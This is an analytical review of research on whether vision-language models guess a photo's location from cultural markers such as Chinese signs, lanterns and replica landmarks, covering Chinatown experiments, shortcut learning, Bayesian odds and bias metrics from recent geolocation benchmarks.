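# Do vision-language models guess location from cultural markers such as signs, lanterns and ethnic enclaves, and how can this be tested?

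## Cultural markers, shortcuts and the task of guessing a photo's location

Image geolocation means working out where a photograph was taken using only what the picture shows. It has uses in navigation, social-media tagging and disaster response. It is also a privacy risk, since a stranger could use it to find where someone took a holiday photo. For years the task required specialised systems. General-purpose vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, can now do it without special training. They often name the right country, and sometimes the right city, from a single street view.

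Some of the evidence for a street view's location comes from cultural markers, visible features that people associate with a nation or community, such as a script, a lantern, a gate, a flag or a style of dress. Chinese shop signs usually mean that the street is in China, but migrants take their signs and festivals with them, and in many cities they have built ethnic enclaves, districts where one community's shops and symbols cluster together. A Chinatown's host city might be Bangkok, London or Lima, while its origin country, the one that people associate with the markers, is China. A model that answers "China" for a photo of Bangkok's Chinatown makes an origin-country error. Testing whether models make this error, and how they avoid it when they do, can help show whether they use the whole scene or rely on its most obvious feature.

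### The task and its scoring

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a typical version of the task in *AI Sees Your Location*. They took 1,200 Google Street View images from 111 cities in 43 countries and removed the metadata, the record of time, place and camera settings stored in an image file. They prompted each model to study details such as vegetation, number plates, flags, language and shops, and then to name the continent, country, city and street. Each model answered three times per image. A name counted as correct if it matched the true one exactly or if OpenAI's GPT-4o judged it to be another name for the same place, such as "Bangalore" for "Bengaluru".

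On a subset of 60 very large cities, GPT-4o named the right country in 81.3% of its answers, the right city in 67.2% and the right street in 3.2%. Jay, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*, tested OpenAI's o1, which scored 84.5% for country but only 14.2% for city. Their 1,602 images came from 1,563 cities, over a third of which had fewer than 200,000 inhabitants. City scores from different tests are hard to compare because they depend heavily on how famous the cities are. Both models date from 2024, and later ones may do better.

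The other way to score an answer is by distance. Huang and colleagues converted each place name to coordinates and measured how far it lay from the true point. They counted an unknown city as an error of 20,015 km, which is halfway round the earth. Jay and colleagues asked for latitude and longitude directly. The average error for o1 was 681 km but the median was 183 km, because a minority of guesses were far off and pulled the average up. Origin-country errors can be this large. For example, placing London's Chinatown in Beijing gives an error of more than 8,000 km.

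Many benchmarks report the share of guesses that fall within a set distance of the true location. *Locatability-Guided Adaptive Reasoning for Image Geo-Localization with Vision-Language Models* (2026) labels the usual thresholds as street (1 km), city (25 km), region (200 km), country (750 km) and continent (2,500 km). *GeoBridge* (2026) treats the continent threshold as coarse and often saturated, meaning that most modern systems already score near the top. The labels are loose enough that a model can put a Singapore street in Kuala Lumpur and still pass at the "country" threshold. They can also hide mistakes about enclaves. Guangzhou is about 1,700 km from Bangkok, so a model that mistakes Bangkok's Chinatown for Guangzhou still passes at 2,500 km. Some researchers avoid this problem by looking up which country, region and city the guessed coordinates fall in and comparing those names with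 the correct ones. This comparison is needed to count how often a model mistakes an enclave for a place in its country of origin. *Pinpoint* (2026) reports both kinds of score.

### What a shortcut is

A high score on any of these measures doesn't show how the model reached its answers. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as those of the real world. In their simplest demonstration, they trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every training picture showed either a star at the top right or bottom left, or a moon at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When they broke the link between position and shape, its accuracy fell to the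 level of random guessing, because it had learned to use position and ignore shape.

A model could have passed the first test using any of at least three rules: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Nothing in the training pictures shows that the researchers wanted the model to go by shape. Only pictures for which the rules give different answers can show which rule the model uses.

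Such pairings are common in photographs because they are common in the world. Red lanterns and Chinese streets go together, though less strictly than position and shape did in the training pictures. Training favours any feature that separates the examples well enough, and Geirhos and colleagues note that collecting far more data does not by itself remove the opportunities for shortcuts. They also recommend not crediting a system with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result. In geolocation, this caution applies to correct answers too. A model that answers "China" for a lantern-lit street in Chengdu is correct, but a simple rule linking lanterns to China would have given the same answer.

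### When a marker is good evidence

Red lanterns are correlated with streets in China because of a third factor, the people who live there, rather than because one causes the other. Statisticians call such a correlation spurious, but this definition is little help in deciding when a model is at fault. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers on spurious correlations and found only 12 that relied on a causal definition. Researchers mostly objected to a correlation on practical grounds: it fails on new data (126 papers), it is irrelevant to the task (104), it can do harm (80), or a person would not use it (53). Bell and Wang also give an example of a useful non-causal link. The moon's phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so a bright night helps predict the tidal range although neither causes the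 other.

Lanterns, too, are relevant to the task, and people use similar cues. Jay and colleagues found that signs and written language were very helpful to both human guessers and models. The serious objection is that such cues may fail on new data, but Bell and Wang point out that researchers rarely specify which new data they mean. The rule "lanterns mean China", learned from photos of Chengdu, works well in Wuhan but badly in Bangkok. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, defines a spurious attribute as one that occurs with several classes and does not predict which class is right. This definition does not settle whether lanterns are spurious, because they occur in several countries but also make China more likely.

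Using the marker is therefore not a mistake in itself. *HoloGeo* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for landmarks, between benign reliance on an informative cue and over-reliance that misleads the prediction. Thinking in odds helps to identify where reliance becomes over-reliance. *PlaNet* (2016), an early neural network for geolocation, used probabilities explicitly. It divided the earth's surface into cells and gave each one a probability, so for a beach in southern California it also gave some probability to Mexico and the Mediterranean. A vision-language model normally outputs a single place name, which hides any such spread, but we can still ask which answer the evidence favours.

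Suppose, using invented numbers, that a collection holds 20,000 photos of streets with red lanterns and Chinese signs, 19,000 from China and 1,000 from Bangkok's Chinatown. Based on the lanterns and signs alone, the odds are 19 to 1 that a photo comes from China rather than Bangkok. Suppose also that Thai script appears in 60% of the Bangkok photos and 0.1% of the photos from China.

| Photos with lanterns and Chinese signs | China | Bangkok |
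|---|---|---|
| Thai script visible | 19 | 600 |
| No Thai script visible | 18,981 | 400 |
| All | 19,000 | 1,000 |

Thai script is 600 times as common in the Bangkok photos as in the Chinese ones (60% divided by 0.1%). Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, says to multiply the earlier odds by this ratio:

odds of Bangkok against China = (1 ÷ 19) × 600 ≈ 32 to 1

Counting the photos in the first row of the table gives the same result, 600 against 19. The multiplication is valid only if the two percentages hold among streets with lanterns, as they do here by construction. A model that answers "China" for such a photo is right to treat the lanterns as evidence, since they favour China by 19 to 1, but wrong to ignore the Thai script.

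That fault would barely lower an ordinary accuracy score. The rule "lanterns mean China" is right on 19,000 of the 20,000 photos, or 95%, and a rule that also checks for Thai script is right on 19,581, or about 98%. Scoring the 1,000 Bangkok photos separately reveals a much larger gap, since the lantern rule gets none of them right and the second rule gets 600.

That still leaves 400 Bangkok photos with no Thai script in view, and the odds are about 47 to 1 that a photo of that sort comes from China. If nothing else in the picture points to Thailand, "China" is the reasonable answer, even though it is wrong. An origin-country error is therefore evidence of a shortcut only when the picture contains something that should have outweighed the lanterns.

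The starting odds need the same care, because they depend on where the photos come from. Jay and colleagues note that Google Street View has little adequate imagery of China, and *GeoContext* (2026) names mainland China as the largest gap in Mapillary, a collection of street images from volunteers. If the invented collection held a tenth as many photos from China, the lanterns would favour China by only 1.9 to 1, and adding the Thai script would put the odds at more than 300 to 1 for Bangkok. Whether an answer is a good guess therefore depends on the set of photos. On a set with no photos from China, a model that habitually avoids answering "China" could be mistaken for a careful one.

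### Why enclaves are useful for testing

Most photos of Chinese signs were taken in China, so the lantern rule and a careful reading of the scene both give "China", and you can't tell from the answer which one the model used. Photos of ethnic enclaves make it possible to tell them apart. In Bangkok's Chinatown, the cultural markers are Chinese but the country is Thailand, so the two rules give different answers, as they did when the stars and moons swapped places. The photos don't need to be edited for this to work. Huang and colleagues used Chinatowns in six cities to look for superficial correlations, and the two models they tested named the host city in most cases.

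Geirhos and colleagues set three conditions for a good test of this type: the test images should differ clearly from the training data, there should be a well-defined right answer, and most current models should struggle. Photos of enclaves have a well-defined right answer, because the camera's location is known. They may not differ clearly from the training data, because tourists often photograph famous Chinatowns and a model may have seen many of those photos in training. Experiments are needed to find out whether most current models struggle with them.

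Enclaves also differ in how much the rest of the scene helps to locate them. In a Chinatown, Thai script is nearly enough to identify the country by itself. English shop signs beside the Chinese ones make mainland China less likely, but they fit London, New York and Sydney equally well. A model could therefore use the English signs to avoid the origin-country error and still be unable to identify the city. To choose between the three, it needs finer evidence, such as road markings, vehicles, brickwork or a telephone number on an awning.

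Which culture such a street displays and where the street is are separate questions. For the photo from Bangkok, the answers are "Chinese" and "Thailand". If a model writes that the lanterns and signs are Chinese and then names Bangkok, its remark about Chinese culture is neither a mistake nor a sign of bias. A model makes the origin-country error when it answers the second question with the answer to the first. A model can also fail in the opposite way, by recognising the road and the traffic and naming Bangkok but missing that the district is Chinese. Only the second question belongs to geolocation, so the wording of the prompt matters. A vague request to say what country a picture shows might draw a reply about the culture. Huang and colleagues avoided most of this ambiguity by asking for the continent, country, city and street that correspond to the view.

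There are three competing explanations for the models' answers. The first is that models use the whole scene, so other evidence can outweigh the most obvious marker. Huang and colleagues interpret their Chinatown results this way. The second is that one salient cue dominates. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, models go by a structure like the Eiffel Tower and fail to place the photo in Las Vegas. The third is that correct answers come from defaults and memory. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) raised this possibility in *VLMs as GeoGuessr Masters*, an earlier version of their paper, where they suggested that models draw more on prior knowledge of places than on reasoning from the image.

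## The Chinatown experiment and the view that models use the whole scene

If models weigh the whole scene, they should be able to place a Chinatown in its host city despite the lanterns and Chinese signs. *AI Sees Your Location* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a small experiment with ten images each of the Chinatowns in Bangkok, Johannesburg, Lima, London, New York and Sydney, one city per continent. These districts share Chinese characters, red lanterns and fai chun, which are paper decorations hung for Chinese New Year.

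They ran the test on OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, the two strongest of the four models in their main experiment. Their standard prompt lists eleven things for the model to analyse step by step: latitude and longitude, sun position, vegetation, natural scenery, buildings, licence plates, road directions, flags, language, shops and pedestrians. They don't describe the procedure again for the Chinatown images, but the scores are consistent with their usual three responses per image. For example, a score of 56.7% is 17 correct responses out of 30, which isn't possible with one response for each of the ten images.

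| Chinatown | GPT-4o, correct city | Gemini 1.5 Pro, correct city |
|---|---|---|
| Bangkok | 90.0% | 73.3% |
| Johannesburg | 56.7% | 66.7% |
| Lima | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| London | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| New York | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Sydney | 100.0% | 76.7% |

Taking the six together, GPT-4o named the right city in 159 of 180 responses (88.3%) and Gemini in 151 (83.9%).

Huang and colleagues conclude that models "do not exclusively rely on obvious cues linking images to China" and that they also use other, more nuanced features. The first claim is modest, because a model could rely heavily on such cues without relying on them exclusively. The second claim goes beyond what the scores show, because Huang and colleagues did not identify the other features or change any of them to see whether the models' answers changed.

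### The case against a simple marker rule

None of the six districts is in China, so a model that guessed China whenever it saw Chinese markers would score close to zero in every row of the table. The lowest score is 17 out of 30, so neither model consistently followed that rule.

The scores also put an upper limit on how often the rule could have decided an answer. An origin-country error is always a wrong answer, and GPT-4o gave 21 wrong answers and Gemini 29. If all of them had named China, the origin-country error rate would be 11.7% for GPT-4o and 16.1% for Gemini. The true rates could be anywhere from zero to those figures.

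The models scored higher on Chinatowns than on ordinary street views. In their main experiment, Huang and colleagues averaged the scores for ordinary street views by United Nations regional group, and all twelve Chinatown scores are higher than the same model's average for the host country's group. For Lima's Chinatown, GPT-4o scored 96.7%, against 73.3% for Latin American and Caribbean cities in general. If the markers led the models to guess China even some of the time, Chinatowns should have been harder to place than ordinary streets.

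This comparison also gives little reason to think that Chinese signs caused the low scores in Johannesburg's Chinatown, which are the lowest in the table for both models. GPT-4o scored 56.7% there and 55.8% on ordinary streets in African cities, while Gemini scored 66.7% and 62.2%.

For Bangkok and Sydney, Huang and colleagues also report scores on ordinary street views of the same city.

| City and model | Ordinary street views | Chinatown |
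|---|---|---|
| Bangkok, GPT-4o | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Bangkok, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83.3% | 73.3% |
| Sydney, GPT-4o | 90.0% | 100.0% |
| Sydney, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.3% | 76.7% |

Only Gemini in Bangkok did worse in the Chinatown. Its ten-point drop amounts to three responses, which could all come from a single image.

Supporters of the whole-scene view can explain these high scores by pointing out that Chinatowns are commercial districts full of shopfronts, where much of the writing is in the local language. A quiet residential street in Bangkok may show no text. Models do seem to rely heavily on text. Jay and colleagues sorted the clues in models' written reasoning into twelve categories and found that "other cultural elements", such as clothing, festivals and customs, were among the least used, along with recognisable landmarks. Lanterns would count as other cultural elements, while Chinese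 characters would count as language, which was very helpful to both models and people.

That finding gives the whole-scene view only limited support. Few ordinary street views show a festival, so models would rarely mention one anyway. A model that relies on text in a Chinatown could be using either the Chinese or the Thai. The high scores could also arise because the six Chinatowns are famous and the models have memorized them or name their cities by default.

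### How precise the scores are

Each score in the Chinatown table rests on ten images, and another ten from the same district might have given a different result. A 95% confidence interval gives an idea of how different. Wilson's formula, a standard choice for small samples, puts the limits of the interval at

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share of correct answers, n is the number of independent answers and z is 1.96. For GPT-4o in Johannesburg, p is 17/30. If all 30 responses were independent, the interval would run from about 39% to 73%.

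The 30 responses were probably not independent, because the model answered three times about each image, and an image that is hard the first time is likely to be hard the next. If the three responses to an image always agreed, the 30 responses would carry only as much information as ten independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 29–81%. The actual correlation between responses to the same image, r, lies somewhere between 0 and 1, and 30 responses carry about as much information as 30 ÷ (1 + 2r) independent ones. If r is 0.5, they are equivalent to 15 independent responses, and the interval is about 33–78%.

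Even the widest interval lies far above zero, so the results count against the rule that Chinese markers mean China despite the small sample. But the sample is too small for reliable comparisons within the table. For instance, GPT-4o beat Gemini by 17 points in Bangkok, but that is a difference of five responses, which two images could account for. The perfect scores are also uncertain, since with ten independent images the interval for a score of 100% extends down to 72%.

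To justify using ten images per city, Huang and colleagues ran a separate check in which Gemini gave one response to each of 20 images per city. They compared its score on all 20 images with its score on a random ten of them. The overall scores were 63.0% for the 20 images and 64.8% for the ten, and in 91.7% of cities the two scores differed by no more than ten points.

This is good evidence that ten images per city are enough for an average over many cities. It is weaker evidence about any one city, because the ten images were part of the 20, so the two scores were bound to be similar. If one half of a set scores ten points above the whole, it scores 20 points above the other half. A difference of that size would be enough to reverse the ranking of the two models in Bangkok or Johannesburg.

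The test also covers only six districts, a problem that more images would not solve. Huang and colleagues chose established Chinatowns with large Chinese communities, so their results may not carry over to a small, recent or little-photographed one. The intervals above do not reflect this uncertainty.

### What the test left out

The most important missing figure is the number of wrong answers that named China. A model that fails to name Johannesburg might have answered Cape Town, New York or Beijing. Only Beijing would be an origin-country error, while Cape Town would mean that the model had recognised South Africa but missed the city. All three count the same in a city-level score, and Huang and colleagues did not publish country or continent scores for the Chinatown images.

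Their other results suggest that many of the misses could be like the Cape Town example. On ordinary images from ten Australian cities, Gemini named the right country in 91.0% of responses but the right city in only 54.3%, so about four-fifths of its wrong city names were in Australia. If it behaved the same way in Sydney's Chinatown, it would have named another Australian city in most of its seven misses there. This is a guess based on different images, though, and the Chinese signs might have changed the pattern.

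A count of the wrong answers would be easy to compare with a baseline. Huang and colleagues measured how often GPT-4o placed their main images on the wrong continent. It put 5.61% of its answers for African images in Asia, 0.72% for North American images and none for images from Oceania. A much higher rate for the Chinatowns of Johannesburg, New York or Sydney would suggest that the markers were leading the model to guess China. Bangkok would need a count by country, since Thailand and China are both in Asia.

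They also did not score whether the models recognised the districts as Chinese. A model might correctly name Lima from a Spanish shop sign without registering the Chinese gate next to it. It would then pass the test without having to weigh a misleading marker against the rest of the scene. The models were prompted to give a written analysis with every answer, so the responses may already mention Chinese signs. Counting these mentions would be a start, although a model's stated reasons do not prove what evidence it used.

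It is also unclear how many of the images contained a strong marker. Huang and colleagues describe what Chinatowns have in common but don't report what each image shows. The peer-reviewed version of the paper from November 2025 and the earlier version describe the test in the same words, and neither gives the source of the Chinatown images. For the main experiment, Huang and colleagues took Street View images at random points near the city centre, with the camera facing in a random direction. Chinatown images collected that way might include a blank wall or a car park. Images chosen by hand would be more likely to show lanterns and gates, but also more likely to show the best-known streets.

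The source of the images could affect the scores a great deal. In another test, Huang and colleagues took their own unpublished photos of six cities. GPT-4o named the right city for all of the Bangkok photos, compared with 63.3% of Street View images of Bangkok, and for 93.3% of the Shanghai photos, compared with 36.7% of Street View images. They suggest that people's photos have a wider view and more context. If the Chinatown images were photos of this kind, that alone could explain why the models did better on them than on ordinary street views. The comparison with ordinary streets is therefore the weakest part of the case for the whole-scene view. The argument from near-zero scores doesn't depend on that comparison, provided that most of the images showed Chinese markers.

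The procedure also discouraged answers that expressed uncertainty. If a response was invalid or gave the location as unknown, the researchers asked again, up to five times. For a picture that shows only Chinese and English signs, the most accurate answer may be "a Chinatown in an English-speaking country", but the model had to name a city. A correct answer might therefore be a lucky guess among the likely cities.

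Huang and colleagues left their two weaker models, LLaMA-3.2-11B-Vision and LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-13B, out of the Chinatown test. On ordinary views of very large cities, LLaMA named the right city in 35.3% of responses and LLaVA in 11.8%. LLaVA often mistook Australian cities for American ones, and the researchers observe that stronger models are better at telling similar places apart. Weaker models may therefore be more likely to place a Chinatown in China, but the experiment didn't test this.

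Another result in the same part of the paper complicates the whole-scene view. Huang and colleagues looked at whether the general style of a place misleads models, and found examples where it seemed to. GPT-4o placed modern urban scenes from Cape Town in San Diego and Nice, and LLaMA mistook a clean, orderly street in Brasília for Sydney. The paper gives no count of such errors, so these may be unusual cases. But they show that a general impression can mislead a model much as a single lantern could, so a model that responds to the look of the whole picture is not necessarily weighing the evidence in it.

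### An earlier Chinatown question and the effect of hints

Slobodkin, Maimon and colleagues (2024) had already tested models on one Chinatown scene in *Visual Riddles*, a benchmark of 400 picture puzzles. They made the pictures with image generators so that no model could have seen them in training. The Chinatown puzzle shows a market street with a Chinese gate, Chinese signs, an American flag on a building, and the Empire State Building in the background. The question is "In which continent could this place be?" The reference answer is North America, because the flag and the tower point to New York's Chinatown despite the Chinese atmosphere.

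They reproduce the screen on which human raters judged nine candidate answers to this question. Five answers give North America, and most of those mention the flag or the tower. Two give Asia. One of these names a city in China, citing the Chinese characters on the buildings and signs, which is the clearest form of the origin-country error. The other two state that the scene could be a Chinatown outside Asia but that the picture has too little evidence to decide, without taking the flag or the tower into account.

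The screen mixes answers from people and models without labelling them, so we can't tell whether either "Asia" answer came from a model. The designers' instructions required that at least one of the tested models fail each puzzle, so some model probably got this one wrong. Because the designers were looking for failures, the puzzle can't be used to estimate how often models fail. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model in their open-ended test, solved 40% of all the puzzles, and people solved 82%.

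The benchmark's test of hints has more bearing on the Chinatown scores. Slobodkin and colleagues wrote a hint for each puzzle that tells the solver where to look without giving away what is there. On a multiple-choice version, hints raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 38% to 66% and GPT-4o's from 55% to 83%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did not improve. Gemini and GPT-4o often had the knowledge to solve a puzzle but had missed the clue.

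The eleven-point prompt in the Chinatown experiment works partly like such a hint, because it includes instructions to examine flags, buildings and language, which are most likely to reveal which city a Chinatown is in. Someone who uploads a holiday photo and asks where it was taken gives no such instructions. The models may do worse on Chinatowns in that situation, and if so, the published scores overstate how well they avoid being misled by cultural markers in everyday use.

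Some evidence weighs against this. When Huang and colleagues asked Gemini for a location without the step-by-step analysis, its score on ordinary views of large cities fell only from 63.0% to 61.0%. But most ordinary streets have no prominent marker to distract the model from other clues, so instructions to look elsewhere may matter more in a Chinatown. Testing the Chinatown images with a plain question would settle this, but Huang and colleagues did not do so.

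Slobodkin and colleagues also tested whether models detect a changed clue. They altered 72 of their pictures so that the original answer became false, then asked models whether that answer was correct for each version. Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted the answer for 74% of the original pictures and 14% of the altered ones. LLaVA-1.6-34B, a weaker model, still accepted it for 53% of the altered pictures. Gemini's result fits the view that a small piece of evidence can change a model's answer. However, this task is easier than geolocation because the answers explained which clue mattered, and the model only had to check whether it was still there.

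### Later models

Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's newer o3 model on ten pairs of images whose cities GPT-4o had got wrong, and it named none of the cities correctly. The images mostly showed smaller or poorer places, and the researchers do not mention any Chinatowns. Nobody appears to have repeated the Chinatown test on models from 2025 or 2026 and published the results, so its findings apply only to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

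## The view that one salient cue dominates the answer

The Chinatown scores rule out a model that always follows Chinese markers, but not one that follows the most conspicuous cue, which on a street in Lima could be a large Spanish shop sign. On this view, the model relies mainly on that one cue and makes too little use of the rest of the scene.

Zhou and colleagues call this fault landmark bias in *HoloGeo*, the source of the earlier example of the Eiffel Tower in Las Vegas. *GeoRC* (2026), a benchmark of written reasoning about location, similarly found that models tend to settle on a single country from one attribute, such as a style of house, while human experts keep considering several.

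Zhou and colleagues define "landmark" broadly, with six types that include architecture, language signs, cultural cues, climate, vegetation and landforms. A string of lanterns or a line of Chinese characters therefore counts as a landmark, just as a tower does. Results for one type may not carry over to another. For example, the Eiffel Tower has only a few copies, while Chinese shop signs are common in many countries.

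### Replica landmarks

Replicas of a building appear outside its usual city, much as Chinese signs appear in Chinatowns outside China, and researchers were using replicas to test location guessing before vision-language models could do the task. *Where in the World is this Image?* (2022) compared two neural networks on photos of similar towers in Paris, Las Vegas, Macau and Hangzhou. ResNet101, a standard image network, misplaced the Las Vegas photo, while TransLocator, the paper's own network, placed it correctly. TransLocator also receives a version of the picture with its parts labeled by type, and the researchers credit its success to its use of the background buildings and vegetation.

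*G3* (2024) describes a system closer to current models. The system looks up photos that resemble the query and gives their coordinates to a large multimodal model, which proposes a location. It correctly located the real Eiffel Tower and an American replica, but not a replica in China. The researchers suggest that the American replica had more reference objects around it. If they are right, the error on the Chinese replica is weak evidence of a shortcut, because a tower with little else in view gives a model little reason to guess anywhere but Paris. The American replica may also have been easier because the system had similar photos to look up.

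The same system correctly identified Paris as the location of a photo of a man with an American flag. The flag did not decide the answer, but the photo also contained French text, which is another salient cue.

Zhou and colleagues describe a contrasting example, where a tower in Hangzhou that resembles the Eiffel Tower strongly biased the model towards France. But all of these examples are single photos that researchers picked to illustrate a point. They show that a replica sometimes misleads a model and sometimes does not, but not how often each happens.

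### Measuring the pull of a cue

Zhou and colleagues go beyond single cases by measuring how much a cue changes the probabilities a model gives to different places. An object detector finds the most prominent cue in a photo, and the model then separately processes the full image, the image with the cue masked out, and the cue alone.

The image of the cue alone determines the "cue's answer", the place that the model associates with the cue when it sees nothing else. The other two images show how much the cue adds to a complete scene. Write c for the cue's answer and t for the true place. Bias Intensity (BI) is then

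BI = ln(P_full(c) ÷ P_masked(c))

and Bias Harmfulness (BH) is

BH = ln([P_full(c) ÷ P_full(t)] ÷ [P_masked(c) ÷ P_masked(t)])

where P_full and P_masked are the model's probabilities with the cue visible and masked, and ln is the natural logarithm. BI is positive when showing the cue makes its answer more probable. BH is positive when showing the cue raises the odds of its answer against the truth.

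Suppose, with invented probabilities, that a model responds as follows to a photo of the Las Vegas tower.

| Place | Full photo | Tower masked |
|---|---|---|
| Paris (the cue's answer) | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Las Vegas (the truth) | 0.15 | 0.60 |

Showing the tower makes Paris eight times as probable, so BI is ln 8, or about 2.08. The odds of Paris against Las Vegas are 1 to 6 with the tower masked and more than 5 to 1 with it in view. That is a 32-fold change, so BH is ln 32, or about 3.47.

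In a photo of Lima's Chinatown, the cue suggests China, but the correct answer is Lima. Suppose that masking the gate and lanterns lowers the probability of China from 0.10 to 0.01 and raises that of Lima from 0.85 to 0.90. BI is then ln 10, about 2.30, and BH is about 2.36. Both are well above zero, yet Lima is the most probable answer with or without the mask. A model could therefore do well on the Chinatown test even if the Chinese markers biased it towards China. BI and BH measure the strength of that bias, which causes a wrong answer only if it outweighs the other evidence.

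The measures can also be negative. Zhou and colleagues report a positive BI and a negative BH for a photo of the Merlion, a statue that symbolises Singapore, because the cue had a strong influence and pointed to the right place. (BH is zero if the cue's answer exactly matches the true label.) In a photo from Ukraine, the model favoured Russia when it saw the cue alone, and again when it saw the scene without the cue. When it saw the whole photo, it shifted from Russia towards Ukraine. A model that just followed its most salient cue would not have done this, but Zhou and colleagues found only a few such cases.

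*GeoContext* objects that both measures require the model's output probabilities, so researchers can't calculate them for models they can reach only through a company's online interface. Researchers can instead ask the same question many times and count the answers, but this works badly for rare answers. If "China" never appears in 50 replies to the masked photo, the formula for BI divides by zero.

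### A strong pull is not always a fault

Bias Harmfulness (BH) is the logarithm of the factor by which the cue multiplies the odds. Despite its name, a high value is not necessarily a mistake. A careful observer could also have a high BH, because some cues should strongly affect the answer, as the Thai script did in the earlier Bangkok example.

Suppose Chinese signs are 50 times as common in street photos from China as in photos from Lima, whatever else the photos show. By Bayes' rule, the signs should then multiply the odds of China against Lima by 50, which gives a BH of ln 50, or about 3.91. The imaginary model with a BH of 2.36 would underweight the signs.

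A positive BH therefore means only that the cue points away from the true location in a particular photo, as the Chinese markers in an enclave nearly always do. To show over-reliance, researchers would have to compare BH with the weight the cue should have.

Masking complicates the comparison further because it removes useful information along with the misleading cue. A box covering a Chinatown gate could also hide a Spanish inscription or the balconies behind the gate. Even a replica can help identify the true location, since an Eiffel Tower beside a casino is good evidence for Las Vegas.

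### How Zhou and colleagues built the benchmark

Zhou and colleagues used the two measures to build LandmarkBias-3K, a set of 3,000 test images. The images came from two large collections, MP-16 (Flickr photos with known coordinates) and Google Landmarks Dataset v2 (landmark photos). They ran the three versions of each image through a model from Alibaba's open Qwen family and kept only images for which BI and BH were both above zero. They then checked the images by hand and removed those whose location was ambiguous.

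This procedure makes low scores partly inevitable, at least for Qwen models, because every image contains a cue that led a Qwen model to a wrong location. The benchmark also can't show how common the fault is, because 3,000 such images could be found in two huge collections whether the fault affects most photos or very few.

The bar for inclusion was also low, since any value above zero was enough. The median BI in the final set is 2.37, so the cue made the answer it suggested about 11 times as probable. But the median BH is only 0.28, so in half of the images the cue shifted the odds against the truth by a factor of 1.32 or less, which is a small effect for images chosen for harmful cues.

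The gap between the two medians suggests that many cues also made the correct answer more probable. In an image with both median values, showing the cue would make the wrong place about 11 times as probable and the right place about eight times as probable. This is only a rough guide because the medians may come from different images, but it fits the concern that masking a cue hides useful information.

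To check whether BI and BH depend on the model, Zhou and colleagues also calculated both for InternVL3-78B, another open model, and the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and sorted each model's values into a low, a middle and a high third. For BI, 57.46% of images fell in the same third for both models, and for BH 54.88% did, where chance would give about 33%. Counting neighbouring thirds as agreement raises the figures to 96.00% and 83.62%, but chance would give about 78%. The results are therefore fairly consistent between the two models on which cues strongly influence the answer, but much less consistent on which cues do harm, so an image that misleads a Qwen model may not mislead GPT-4o.

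### What the scores show

GPT-4o placed 30.53% of the benchmark's images within the 25 km city threshold and 67.83% within the 750 km country threshold. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, much smaller than the model in the check above, scored 16.83% and 44.57%. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further to reduce landmark bias, and the resulting model, which they also call HoloGeo, reached 27.27% and 68.20%.

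They attribute the low scores of existing models to landmark bias, but their results on three ordinary photo collections make that explanation harder to accept. Two of the collections, IM2GPS and IM2GPS3k, contain many landmarks and tourist sights, while the third, YFCC4k, is a random selection of 4,000 Flickr photos.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, city | HoloGeo, city | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, country | HoloGeo, country |
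|---|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC4k | 11.5% | 18.9% | 24.1% | 51.5% |
| LandmarkBias-3K | 16.83% | 27.27% | 44.57% | 68.20% |
| IM2GPS3k | 27.9% | 38.5% | 49.9% | 70.8% |
| IM2GPS | 35.0% | 47.3% | 59.1% | 76.8% |

Both models did better on the images with misleading cues than on the random Flickr photos, probably because many Flickr photos show nothing that would identify a place, while a prominent landmark usually gives some clue to the location. A low score on LandmarkBias-3K could therefore reflect difficult photos as much as misleading cues. To separate the two, Zhou and colleagues would need images of similar difficulty in which the salient cue points to the right place.

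GPT-4o missed the country threshold on about a third of the images. As with the Chinatown scores, though, the results don't show how many of the wrong answers named the place the cue suggested.

The TransLocator row in Zhou and colleagues' results table for LandmarkBias-3K appears to be a mistake. It lists accuracy of 18.60% for city, 27.00% for region and 41.10% for country. Elsewhere, the paper gives the same three figures for TransLocator on YFCC4k, and these match the YFCC4k scores that *Where in the World is this Image?* published in 2022. A network is very unlikely to get identical scores on two different sets of images, so the row was probably copied from one table to the other. The error doesn't affect the figures for GPT-4o or Qwen, but TransLocator's row can't be used as evidence about misleading cues.

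### Lanterns and signs among the cue types

Zhou and colleagues broke down Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy by the type of cue in the image. For architecture and language signs, accuracy was low for cities but noticeably higher for countries. Accuracy was comparatively high for images with climate cues, and low at every level for those with vegetation, landforms or cultural cues.

A Chinatown combines two of these types, since Chinese characters are language signs and lanterns are cultural cues. To explain the results for signs, Zhou and colleagues suggest that a script or language gives a model a rough idea of the region but not the exact city. That works when the sign is in the local language. A Chinese sign in Lima points to the wrong region, so the pattern for signs in general may not apply to enclaves.

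Their explanation for cultural cues is that many regions share them, so a model has to combine them with the surroundings and fails to do so when one element dominates. The low scores alone don't establish this, because photos in which a lantern or a costume is the most prominent object may contain less text and fewer recognisable buildings, which would make them hard to place even for a model that weighed everything in view. BI would allow a better comparison between types, because it measures how much the cue changed the model's probabilities for the same photo.

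### Training a model to use more of the scene

If models learn in training to rely on one cue, different training should weaken that reliance. Zhou and colleagues began with 30,000 photos. For each one, larger models marked several informative regions, described what each suggested about the location, and combined the clues into an answer. One photo shows the coloured lanterns of Hội An. Its notes describe the lanterns as a sign of cultural heritage and give the answer as Vietnam. Examples like this could teach a model that lanterns do not always mean China.

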